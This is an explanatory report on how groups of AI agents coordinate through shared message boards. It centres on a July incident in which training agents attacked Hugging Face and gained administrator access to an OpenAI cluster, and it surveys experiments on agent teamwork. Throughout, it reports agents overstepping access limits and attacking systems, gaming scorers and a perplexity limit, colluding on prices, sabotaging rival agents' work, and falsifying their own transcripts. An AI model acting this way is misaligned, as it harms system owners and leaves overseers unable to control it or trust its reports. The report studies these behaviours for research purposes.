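On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, a group of connected computers. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products, but it had to rebuild the cluster. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model.

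METR's investigation did not cover this later attack, and much about it remains unclear. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a newer model may have discovered the message board for the first time. OpenAI's report partly supports this. The agents that found the earlier group's leftover material on 19 July ran on a model from the same family as Astra, which was then unreleased. They used the material to regain administrator access to the package repository.

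## What happens when experimenters provide the message board

The July agents had to find their own channel, most of those on the board had tasks they could not solve, and nearly all ran on a model trained for collaboration. Because these conditions occurred together, we can't tell from this case which of them produced the teams. Experimenters who provide the board can change one condition at a time, beginning with what they tell the agents. Some order the agents to form teams, some don't mention that other agents exist, and others fall in between.

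### Building a game on instruction

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic ran the experiment with five Claude models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

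Anthropic also tried three prompts. The baseline prompt told agents to form teams and work together, but not which teams to form. The second listed the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from that agent.

According to Anthropic, the prompt used made little difference. The games did not run at human speed, had confusing interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes these problems to the models' poor taste in games, which a chief executive with the same taste was unlikely to correct. Organisation might matter more on a task the models are better at.

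Anthropic's chief executive agent also had less to offer than PHASEONE[big], which could work from another agent's notes. The chief executive was a copy of the agents it directed, and its only authority came from the prompt. In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company staffed by agents and gave its chief executive even less authority. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports that he prompted one agent to act as chief executive, but the software gave it no control over the others, and they were not set up to follow it. After one meeting, the agents kept planning a company outing until they had used up $30 of credit.

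Anthropic learned more from how the agents handled their code. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes that takes effect only when someone merges it into the main version. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that agents had merged by the end of the 12 hours.

Anthropic also measured how much agents worked on the same files. For each file an agent contributed to, it took the proportion that other agents had written, then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files where the agent had written more of the code. Suppose an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another. Other agents wrote 10 percent of the first file and 90 percent of the second, so the agent's code-sharing score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A score of zero means the agent shared no files.

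Agents on the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. In the groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and both closed few of them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared a fair amount of code and merged most of their changes. A high merge rate can therefore mean either that agents coordinated well or that they hardly worked together.

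Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steepest for the two oldest models. Some decline is expected because the number of pairs of agents whose changes could conflict rises from 45 in a group of 10 to 3,160 in a group of 80.

Copies of one model also tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the experiment, all 30 agents started together, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic asked another group to work together while each agent built something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have compared notes on the forum. Similarity helped the July agents understand very short messages, but here it led agents to duplicate one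 another's work.

### Searching for software flaws

Agents depend on one another much less when they look for flaws in existing software, because one agent can miss a flaw without invalidating what another finds. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and identical instructions to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent scored the findings by deciding whether each reported vulnerability was real and new. For comparison, other agents searched independently, each in its assigned part of the code.

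With Mythos Preview, the group with the forum found 266 vulnerabilities while processing 27 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), or about ten per million. The independent agents found 21 in 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

However, roughly half of the vulnerabilities the group found were outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. Within those directories, the group and the independent agents found vulnerabilities at a similar rate. Much of the group's lead therefore came from its freedom to search elsewhere, which Anthropic could also have given to agents without a forum.

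The forum may still have influenced what the agents found. They built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Both searches found the same 12 vulnerabilities, but the independent agents also found nine that the much larger group missed. A group of Opus 4.8 agents with the same kind of forum found 41 vulnerabilities, so a forum doesn't guarantee a large number of findings.

### Research with a shared forum

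Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a smaller group, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, that searched for better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. Each copy had a walled-off workspace, and they shared a forum and file storage. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* notes that Anthropic gave each agent a deliberately vague starting direction and then left it to work on its own.

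The scorer calculated how much of the gap between the two models the training had closed:

(trained student − weak teacher) / (student's full ability − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60, the student's full ability is 80 and training brings the student to 75, the student has gained 15 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and its own full ability, so the result is 0.75. The agents reached 0.97 on one dataset in five days, using about 800 hours of agent time and roughly $18,000. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. This comparison doesn't show what the forum contributed, because the agents also had far more working hours. The advantage disappeared when Anthropic tried the results in production, according to The Decoder.

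The agents also found ways to cheat the scorer. It ran on a remote server, which kept the correct labels out of their reach, but they could submit as often as they liked and see each score. Anthropic found that limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still found the same cheats. A single agent could do this too, so it isn't evidence that they cheated as a team. But unlike the July group, these agents could see which tricks worked.

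### A week of debates

The AI Village, a project in which agents with their own computers share a group chat, is a looser case. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* covers a week in which the agents received the instruction in its title. The agents, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, formed teams and completed ten debates. The side opposing the motion won seven. The agents forfeited many speeches because they missed their turns or were busy preparing on their computers.

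In the last two days, the agents abandoned the debates to document what they thought were bugs in the platform, although a human organiser had told them to stick to debating. They could not reproduce 48 percent of the bugs they tested. The agents may have drawn one another into this project through the chat, or each may have run into the same problems with its own computer, and there was no group without a chat to compare them with. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary of the week, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes, so it is weak evidence even for what happened.

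### The Gemma collaboration

Hugging Face, the company that the July agents attacked, has run a much larger project with its own message board. It and the team behind Google's Gemma models invited people to send in agents that would try to make Gemma 4 E4B generate text faster. Over six days, more than 100 agents exchanged over 1,300 messages and submitted almost 500 solutions.

Each agent had its own storage, and a server controlled what agents could add to the common workspace, so no agent could delete the others' work or rewrite the instructions. The workspace had a message board, an inbox for each agent, shared files and a leaderboard. Agents could also set up task forces with their own folders.

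The instructions gave the goal, the rules and how success was measured, but left open how agents should search for solutions or organise themselves. Agents formed groups anyway. They tagged others working on related ideas, recruited them to a line of research and labelled submissions to show whose work each built on. Agents without much computing power did research and fixed code while others ran the experiments.

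Hugging Face calls this behaviour emergent, and nobody assigned the agents to groups. But the agents had some prompting, since the organisers presented the project as a collaboration and supplied a tool for creating task forces. The people who sent the agents in could also have given them further instructions.

Scores on the leaderboard rose almost fivefold, from about 100 tokens per second to 491.8. The fastest submission was nearly as fast on a private set of prompts, at 487.6. The organisers had set a limit on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a reference text, to stop agents from gaining speed by degrading the model. Some agents found ways to make the model worse while staying within the limit. The fastest submission lost 15 points on GPQA-Diamond and 40 points on MMLU-Pro, two tests of knowledge and reasoning.

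Other agents objected on the board that agents could cheat the measure. They called for a stricter one and submitted only changes that preserved quality. The organisers then added the two knowledge tests for the top submissions. The fastest submission that kept the model's quality reached 315 tokens per second, still about three times the starting speed. Unlike the July agents, the objectors used a board that the organisers read, so their complaints could change the scorer.

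The board may also have narrowed the search. Agents quickly settled on a few approaches and avoided others, such as writing custom methods for compressing the model. Hugging Face suspects that newcomers read the first ideas on the board and posted similar ones. Nobody ran the challenge with agents working separately, so we don't know whether they would have tried a wider range of ideas, or how much of the speed gain came from working together.

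### Stuck agents with a board they could use

Giving agents somewhere to talk isn't enough to make them a team. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has about 200,000 verified members. Science News reports that the network has no consistent leaders and that votes and comments don't change how the agents behave. Humans wrote some of its most alarming posts. The agents also had no common task, so they had little reason to organise.

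Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, gave agents a reason to talk but no instruction to cooperate. They wanted to reproduce the first step of the July case, in which a stuck agent asks others for help. They ran 70 agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers. Half could not finish their tasks because they lacked a decryption key, which, according to a note, had gone to another agent by mistake. A line in a configuration file listed a message board, and no rule forbade using it. In the control version, the same line listed a read-only copy of some files, but the board was still running.

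Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted a request for it, and all 35 read other agents' posts. The first request came 62 seconds after the experiment began. In the control version, none of the 70 agents posted. Unlike PHASEONE10841, these agents did not have to discover that others existed or find a way to write to them.

Wang, Alam and colleagues calculate that chance would produce a difference this large only about three times in 10,000. Their calculation assumes the agents acted independently, but the agents read one another's posts, so one early request could have prompted several others. The control is still convincing evidence that listing the board mattered, because no agent used it when the file didn't mention it.

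The requests did not lead to a team. Across all the experiment's runs, none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no key changed hands. An agent with a key could finish its own task and had no reason to look for messages. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, agents often did favours for a stranger, but they saw the requests in a shared channel. On the July board, nearly every agent was stuck and looking for something, so requests had many readers. A board may therefore connect agents that need help with each other more easily than with agents that could help them.

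A rule against messaging other agents did not stop the requests. In a run with this rule, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted. That share was much larger than in the run without the rule, but the rule probably didn't cause the increase, because the researchers had also made the group larger and added a sentence about scoring.

Models may also differ in how readily they ask for help. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) found that stuck agents rarely asked simulated peers for help, but asked far more often when the prompt said they had been trained to collaborate.

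### Faulty tests and an optional board

The agents in the key experiment needed something that another agent had. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) instead gave teams of three tasks that nobody could complete honestly, which is closer to the July agents' situation. Each of the seven coding tasks contained a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. The teams could pass only by editing the test, which the instructions forbade.

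Each team shared a code repository and a message board. Agents could read the board or post to it without using a turn, and its header invited them to comment. Nobody told them to cooperate. Some teams had three GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and others combined GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Zhang tried each kind of team with three combinations of instructions and tools, for 42 team runs in all.

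The agents posted an average of 14 to 32 messages per run, depending on the set-up. They used the board mainly to share evidence about the faulty test. When one agent posted that a line was contradictory, the others usually inspected the code before agreeing or changing course. Agents also posted 22 messages telling their teammates what not to do and sometimes reported the problem to a human.

Teams that mixed models noticed the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three GPT-5.6 Sol agents. This difference is suggestive, but chance would produce one at least this large about one time in eight. Zhang suggests that different models contribute different habits, with GPT-5.6 Sol often finding the fault and Claude Fable 5.1 warning the others and alerting a human.

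Zhang's results don't include how often the teams edited the test, so we can't tell whether the message board made cheating more or less common. There may have been little cheating for the board to spread, since agents of the same three models never edited the test in 46 runs where they worked alone and saw no message about another agent or a supposed permission.

These agents could get out of the task more easily than the July agents could. The first message told them that no change to the source code could satisfy the test, and they could choose to stop or alert a human. They could also check one another's claims by reading the test, which may explain why they didn't spread a false belief like the one about the July judge.

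Zhang did not plant any messages recommending the forbidden edit. Doing so would show more directly whether agents copy a cheat, but it requires a comparison with agents that saw no such message. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) shows why. Researchers planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, and some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so they could not have copied it from them. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) includes such a comparison: a scripted teammate posts either a deviant or an honest message about a faulty test, or says nothing.

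### Competitors and conflicting goals

Agents formed groups most readily, without being told to, when this directly raised their own scores. Anthropic had three to eight agents buy the same product at the same wholesale price and sell it at prices they chose, with each trying to maximise its own profit. In a game like this, each seller has a reason to undercut the others until almost no profit is left, so they all do better if they agree to keep prices high.

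When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed the channel, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Agents that can communicate don't always cooperate, even when they are copies of each other. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if they cooperate but each has an incentive to betray the other. The agents could talk, but they all chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which reduced their rewards.

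Agents can also treat one another as enemies when their tasks conflict. In another experiment, Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. Agents on every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work.

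Some agents later apologised in notes left with the code and agreed on a truce. All three agents agreed to a truce in 98 percent of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. The July agents rarely had this problem, because one agent passing did not stop another from passing.

### Agents that did not know about one another

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave each of four copies of a model a short arithmetic problem and access to a store where it could save a value under a name and look it up later. They did not tell the agents that the others existed, and the prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace. In fact, all four agents shared it, and two of them needed each other's results.

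In one run, the first of these two agents had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the second had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Each had at most 20 steps to submit the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. Each saved its own sum in the store, checked the store again, found the other sum and submitted the right answer.

The researchers ran nine models, usually 50 times each. Both agents got the right answer in 48 of 50 runs with GPT-6 Astra and 30 of 40 valid runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, but in none of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5 and none of 100 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. A second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment and got very similar results for these models. In a further experiment, the researchers gave each agent a private store with the same instructions, and GPT-6 Astra's successes fell from 49 of 50 runs to none.

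Success required one agent to save its result and the other to look at the store afterwards. The models that did badly mostly failed to save anything. When the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, all four models they tested used them and succeeded in at least 48 of 50 runs in the original laboratory.

Whether agents looked at the store again depended heavily on one sentence in the prompt, which told them to check their workspace again before submitting. GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's value in all 50 runs with that sentence and in one run without it. Without the sentence, they still looked at the store once at the beginning, when it was empty, but almost never looked again. The second researcher got the same two figures.

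These agents shared information and passed because of it, but they probably didn't mean to cooperate. GPT-6 Astra agents saved their results just as often when the store was private, which suggests they were making notes for themselves. In the original laboratory's main runs, 381 agents needed a partner's result and read another agent's entry, but only 21 of them mentioned another party in their reasoning.

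The task gave both agents the same names for the two values, which made this accidental sharing easier because each could look for them by name. When the second researcher wrote different tasks and instructions, GPT-6 Astra's successes fell to 13 of 50, though some other settings also changed.

The July agents went much further than this, but some boards in OpenAI's training runs also began with a note an agent had left for itself. The shared store reproduces that beginning under controlled conditions. This didn't require any agent to be stuck on an impossible task or to set out to cheat.

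## When communication raises a team's score

The agents with a shared store passed because each could use it to get a number it needed that only the other had. In most tests, an agent starts with everything it needs to attempt its task, so messages must help in some other way to justify the time spent on them.

Whether communication raises a team's score depends on how the work is divided. Fifty unrelated bugs are independent subtasks, because fixing one doesn't affect the others, so a team can split them up and finish sooner even if its members never talk. The steps of a long calculation are dependent subtasks. Each needs the result of the one before, so extra agents mostly wait. Agents need to communicate when none of them has all the information. If two agents have each read half of a contract, one must tell the other what it read before either can judge the whole.

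### Amdahl's law and the cost of messages

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the most that a group can gain in speed by working in parallel. Suppose a job takes one agent a day. A share *f* of the work can be split among *n* agents, and the rest has to happen in order. The ordered part still takes 1 − *f* of a day, while the split part takes only *f*/*n*. The team is therefore faster than one agent by a factor of

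*S* = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 90 percent of the work can be split, ten agents are 1/(0.1 + 0.09) = 5.3 times as fast as one. A hundred agents are 1/(0.1 + 0.009) = 9.2 times as fast, so the extra 90 agents less than double the team's speed. No team can reach ten times the speed of one agent, because the tenth of the work that must be done in order takes the same time however many agents there are.

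The law leaves out the time that agents spend communicating. On a message board, each agent may have to read what all the others post, so its reading grows with the size of the group. If every additional agent costs each of the others a fraction *c* of a day in reading, the formula becomes

*S* = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n* + *c*(*n* − 1)).

With an invented communication time of half a percent of a day (*c* = 0.005), ten agents are 4.3 times as fast as one. A team of 13 or 14 is fastest, at 4.4 times, while a team of a hundred is only 1.7 times as fast as one agent. Agents can lower *c* by reading selectively, which is what the mailboxes and message labels on the July board were for.

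Working faster raises a team's score when an agent would otherwise run out of budget. If the agent would have passed anyway, it passes sooner and the score stays the same.

### Small coding teams

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each coding job had 20 parts. In the most parallel version, 18 parts were independent. In the mixed version, 10 formed a chain, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. Under the law, five agents can work at most about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one in these three versions, respectively.

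When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the teams gained most on the parallel jobs and almost nothing on the serial ones, as the law predicts. Even on the parallel jobs, they typically worked only 2.19 times as fast as one agent, below the limit for their size. The shortfall came mainly from the GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams.

The researchers then let the agents choose their own parts and message one another. Across all the jobs, the median speedup fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical team that organised itself was slower than a single agent. Team members edited the same file at once, overwrote one another's work and started parts that relied on others not yet built. The median number of tests that failed during the work rose from 4 to 19. The teams also spent more rounds talking without finishing anything.

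Agents that chose their own work spent less time waiting, because a fast agent could pick up what a slow one had left. They waited a median of 1.42 seconds for the slowest member of their team, compared with 2.64 seconds when the parts were fixed. This advantage was far too small to make up for the conflicts.

These results show what agents can lose by negotiating who does what, but they are weaker evidence about the value of a coordinator such as PHASEONE[big], because a coordinating agent would have to find out which parts depended on which, something the researchers already knew.

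On the serial jobs, teams with assigned parts also used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and worked only 1.13 times as fast.

### Teams and single agents with the same budget

A team may beat a single agent only because it did more work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore gave each team, in total, the same maximum number of steps as a single agent. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compared several ways of organising a team. In one, the agents never communicated, and software joined their answers without comparing them. In another, all the agents debated one another. In a third, they reported only to a coordinator.

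Here are the average scores on four of the six tests. Some of them are calculated from the percentage changes that the researchers report.

| Test | One agent | Team without messages | Team that debates | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

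Financial analysis splits easily into separate questions. The team without messages scored 20 points higher than a single agent, and communication added only another six to eight points. In web research, a team that didn't communicate did much worse than one agent, while a team that debated did slightly better than one agent.

In the crafting test, communication helped the teams, but they still did far worse than a single agent. That agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the item. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item. Only the crafting was necessary, and the other two jobs used up steps and produced messages.

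The table probably overstates the value of communication itself. When agents debate or report to a coordinator, the other agents or the coordinator can also catch mistakes. The team without messages had no such check, so one agent's error could go straight into the final answer.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower the score on tasks where one agent already scored above about 45 percent. This makes sense because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while messages take just as much effort. But debate raised the score on office tasks even though a single agent already scored 63 percent, and the researchers' statistical model explains only about 37 percent of the variation in performance.

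*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar comparison on questions that require several linked facts, while holding constant the number of tokens that models use for reasoning. Across three families of models and five kinds of team, a single agent matched or beat a team unless something interfered with its ability to use the material it was given. The paper concludes that many of the gains others have reported for teams come from extra computation rather than teamwork.

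Because the July group had about 1,200 agents and about 1,200 budgets, beating one agent would have shown very little, and the right comparison is with 1,200 agents working alone.

### Dependent work with a reliable check

Agents can do well on dependent subtasks if they quickly learn how their choices affect one another. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026), three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each planned routes for three robots on a shared floor. A route that looked good to one agent could cause a collision with another agent's robot.

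The agents worked in rounds. Each proposed new routes for its own robots while the other routes stayed fixed. A program then checked every proposal against the whole plan and accepted a set of changes that improved it. The program also reported which robots had collided, so the agents could look for routes that avoided those collisions.

The team found a collision-free plan in every run, and its plans were better than those of a single agent controlling all the robots. Without the information about collisions, the team rarely avoided them. On a larger version of the task, six agents finished their search about twice as fast as one agent, by the median.

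Very little of this was conversation. The agents benefited from a program, which most teams lack, that could score any plan exactly and pass on the relevant facts. Ilin and Richtárik also accept that a team uses a larger total budget than a single agent, so their result is not directly comparable with the equal-budget tests.

### Information split between agents

Communication helps most clearly when no agent knows enough to succeed alone, but agents lose a good deal when they pass information on. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss by testing 32 models on six-by-six mazes in three ways. Each model first solved mazes alone with a complete map, then worked alone with two partial maps that together showed the whole maze. Finally, two copies of the model received one partial map each and had to agree on every move, with up to 50 turns of conversation.

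The score measures how much of the route a team completed correctly. If the shortest route has eight steps and the team's last valid position is two steps from the goal, the team's score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. A team that ends up further from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone. About a third also did worse with two partial maps than with one complete map, so combining the maps was part of the difficulty. But comparing pairs with a single agent that had both partial maps isolates the loss caused by working with another agent.

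In one of the simpler failures, two copies of xAI's Grok-3 used coordinates such as (1,2) without saying whether the row or the column came first, and the two read them differently. OpenAI's o3 avoided this by opening with a full description of its coordinate system, its starting position and the information it needed. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols on the map meant.

Scores also depended on which agent spoke first. When o3 and GPT-4.1-mini worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 began and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did, because o3 tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker agents that then finished the maze alone. This suggests that much of the loss came from agents not agreeing on how to communicate, which they can correct early on. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones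 may lose less.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, measured the loss on decisions about contracts, taxes, company accounts, medical research and software. For most problems, they identified a minimal set of facts that were enough for the right decision only if an agent had all of them. They then compared three conditions:

- One model received all the facts.
- A team received the same facts, with one fact per agent, and a coordinator chose who spoke.
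- The team received documents that contained the facts, and each agent had to find its own.

Across eight models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points when the researchers split the facts among a team, and by a further 19.9 points when the agents had to find the facts in documents. The researchers call the first drop the communication gap and the second the retrieval gap. A single agent can also miss something in a long document, so the retrieval gap isn't purely a teamwork problem.

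Despite both gaps, communication let the teams solve many problems that no member could have solved alone. Each agent had only part of the information it needed and would have had to guess without the others. The teams still solved fewer problems than one agent would have if it had known everything, so when a tester can give all the information to one agent, that is usually the better choice.

### Messages that help and messages that mislead

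Longer messages recovered some of the lost information. When Park and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.5's messages from 32 tokens to 128 in two sets of legal problems, its success rate rose from 55.3 to 78.6 percent. Raising it again to 256 tokens brought no further gain, presumably because 128 tokens were already enough for what the agents needed to share.

More messages could also do harm. In a set of tax problems, some agents had none of the relevant facts. When the researchers gave those agents the original documents to read, the team's success rate fell from 69.7 to 22.5 percent, even though the agents with the relevant facts had the same information as before.

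To find out why, the researchers repeated only the final decision, using the same conversations. The model making the decision succeeded 21.2 percent of the time when it had all the messages, and 68.9 percent of the time after the researchers deleted those from agents that had no relevant facts. The right information had been in the conversation, but the other messages had either contradicted it or made it harder to find.

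Agents that read earlier messages can build on them or repeat their mistakes. Park and colleagues edited conversations between agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Adding correct conclusions that combined information from the conversation raised the success rate by 6 to 18 points, depending on the models. Removing sentences in which an agent relied on another agent's error raised it by 1 to 8 points, and the smaller of these gains could be due to chance. Reading one another's messages therefore probably did these agents more good than harm.

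A public board spreads both effects to many more agents, which is how the July agents came to share a false belief about a judge as well as a method that worked.

### Scoring teamwork separately from results

A team's final score doesn't show whether its members worked well together. An early attempt to measure this separately was *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025), which divided tasks into milestones and used a language model to record which agents contributed to each. If there are *M* milestones and *N* agents, and agent *j* contributes to *n*ⱼ of them, the team's milestone score is

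(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*_N)/(*N* × *M*).

This measure can give a team a lower score than a single agent for the same work. One agent that completes all ten milestones of a task scores 1, but two agents that split the ten evenly score only 0.5. Zhu and colleagues found that the milestone score fell as they added agents to a research task, but this could happen even if the larger teams worked just as well.

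They also had a language model rate each team's communication and planning on a five-point scale, and averaged the two ratings into a coordination score. A high coordination score didn't guarantee a good result. In a Minecraft building task, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of the five models, 75 out of 100, but a task score of only 0.21. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 61.5 for coordination and 33.6 for the task.

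*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on what they achieve together instead of how their messages read. In its game, ALEM, teams of three explore, gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. Some jobs require several agents to act on the same target at the same time. Others require one agent to start the job and another to finish it within a short time.

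A team's base score is the share it earns of the rewards for ordinary progress, and its coordination score is the share it earns of the rewards for joint work. The total score combines the two kinds of reward, but it is not the sum of the two percentages. These are the results on the hardest setting:

| Team | Base score | Coordination score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
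| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Programs trained on the game | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Three of the researchers | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.4 had the second-highest total of the language models, but most of it came from ordinary progress. Its agents traded resources more often than any other model's, but they were much worse at the joint jobs. Gemma 4 31B had nearly the same total, with about twice the coordination score.

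The human result is a rough guide at best, because it comes from a single session in which people who had helped create the game completed only 455 of a possible 10,000 steps.

When the researchers switched off communication, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 percent and Gemma's from 8.8 to 3.8. Their base scores changed much less, with Gemini's falling from 13.8 to 11.6 percent and Gemma's rising from 7.3 to 8.3. Judging by how the other results combine, Gemini's total would have fallen from 15.4 to about 9 percent and Gemma's from 8 to about 6. Communication raised the teams' total scores in this game almost entirely by helping with the joint jobs.

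What the agents talked about may explain some of the difference between the two models. About 36 percent of Gemini's messages were about timing, compared with 22 percent of Gemma's. Timing matters a great deal in this game because two agents may have to act in the same step.

### Why the July agents could still work together

Coordination scores can be below 20 percent, yet hundreds of agents shared tools and organised an attack in July, partly because most of them were copies of one model. Davidson and colleagues found that the odds of a disagreement were 40 percent lower between copies than between different models. Tessera and colleagues tried six teams that mixed models, and all six had lower coordination scores than the same models averaged when each played with its own copies, by a mean of 3.3 percentage points.

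But copies with a common goal can still fail to coordinate. The pairs in the mazes were also copies trying to reach the same place, and they got lost. The July agents had an easier coordination task. A pair in a maze had to agree on every move, so one misunderstanding could ruin the attempt. If a July agent misread a message, it usually wasted some of its own time, and the others could carry on.

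The July agents also rarely had to act at the same moment. In ALEM, language models did better when one agent could start a job and another finish it than when they had to act together. On the July board, an agent could use a message hours after it was posted. Long budgets also gave agents time to ask again or try another partner. Extra time helps when agents can use it to recover from failed attempts. It isn't enough by itself, since many ALEM teams survived for long periods and achieved little.

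The number of attempts probably mattered most. Even if only 5 percent of the nearly 25,000 messages that the July agents addressed to one another had led to anything useful, that would have been more than 1,200 messages. In an experiment with mazes, the reported result is an average, so each failure lowers the score. On the board, one success could spread to hundreds of agents. Investigators looking back also tend to pay more attention to the projects that grew than to the requests nobody answered.

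Training could also have made the July agents better at teamwork than the models in most of these experiments. Park and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding it only for the quality of a team's final decision. Its score on financial problems rose from 33.5 to 41.1 percent in teams of four, which were larger than the teams it had trained in on those problems. The share of problems on which every agent spoke rose from 62.5 to 82.5 percent, although the researchers had not rewarded speaking. OpenAI had trained its research model directly for collaboration, with far more resources, so the results of models not trained for teamwork may be a poor guide to what that model could do.

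Better communication habits don't always raise scores much, however. In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained a coordinator and its team on contracts and then tested them on merger agreements. After training, the coordinator questioned every agent on all 26 problems, up from 20, but the average score rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 percent.

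## How coordination is measured and what it does to test results

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, working out what roughly 1,200 agents had done in July. They had the contents of the message board and the transcripts of the agents that used it. This was far more text than people could read, so the investigators had AI agents read most of it and then tried to find out how far they could trust the results.

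### The board and the transcripts

OpenAI gave METR a copy of the part of its package repository that held the main board, about 20 million files and directories. The investigators kept the 1.2 million whose names began with "zz", the agents' usual opening for a message. With help from an OpenAI researcher, they checked the other 18.8 million and concluded that these were not deliberate messages, though most seemed to be left over from cheating on cybersecurity tasks.

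Most of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of files. To identify them, a program grouped entries that looked like numbered pieces, put each group in order and tried to decode it. After counting each file once, the investigators had over 70,000 messages and files, which they sorted by wording.

The count of signed messages is more reliable than the counts of questions, ideas and assignments, because the investigators could check each signature against the agents' published keys.

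On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in at Hugging Face. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them.

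OpenAI then used a simpler rule and supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained both the board's address and the "zz" prefix. Together with the earlier set, which partly overlapped, this made about 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators corrected some of their mistakes using the additional transcripts. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was part of an agent's name. They also learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

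### Checking for missing agents

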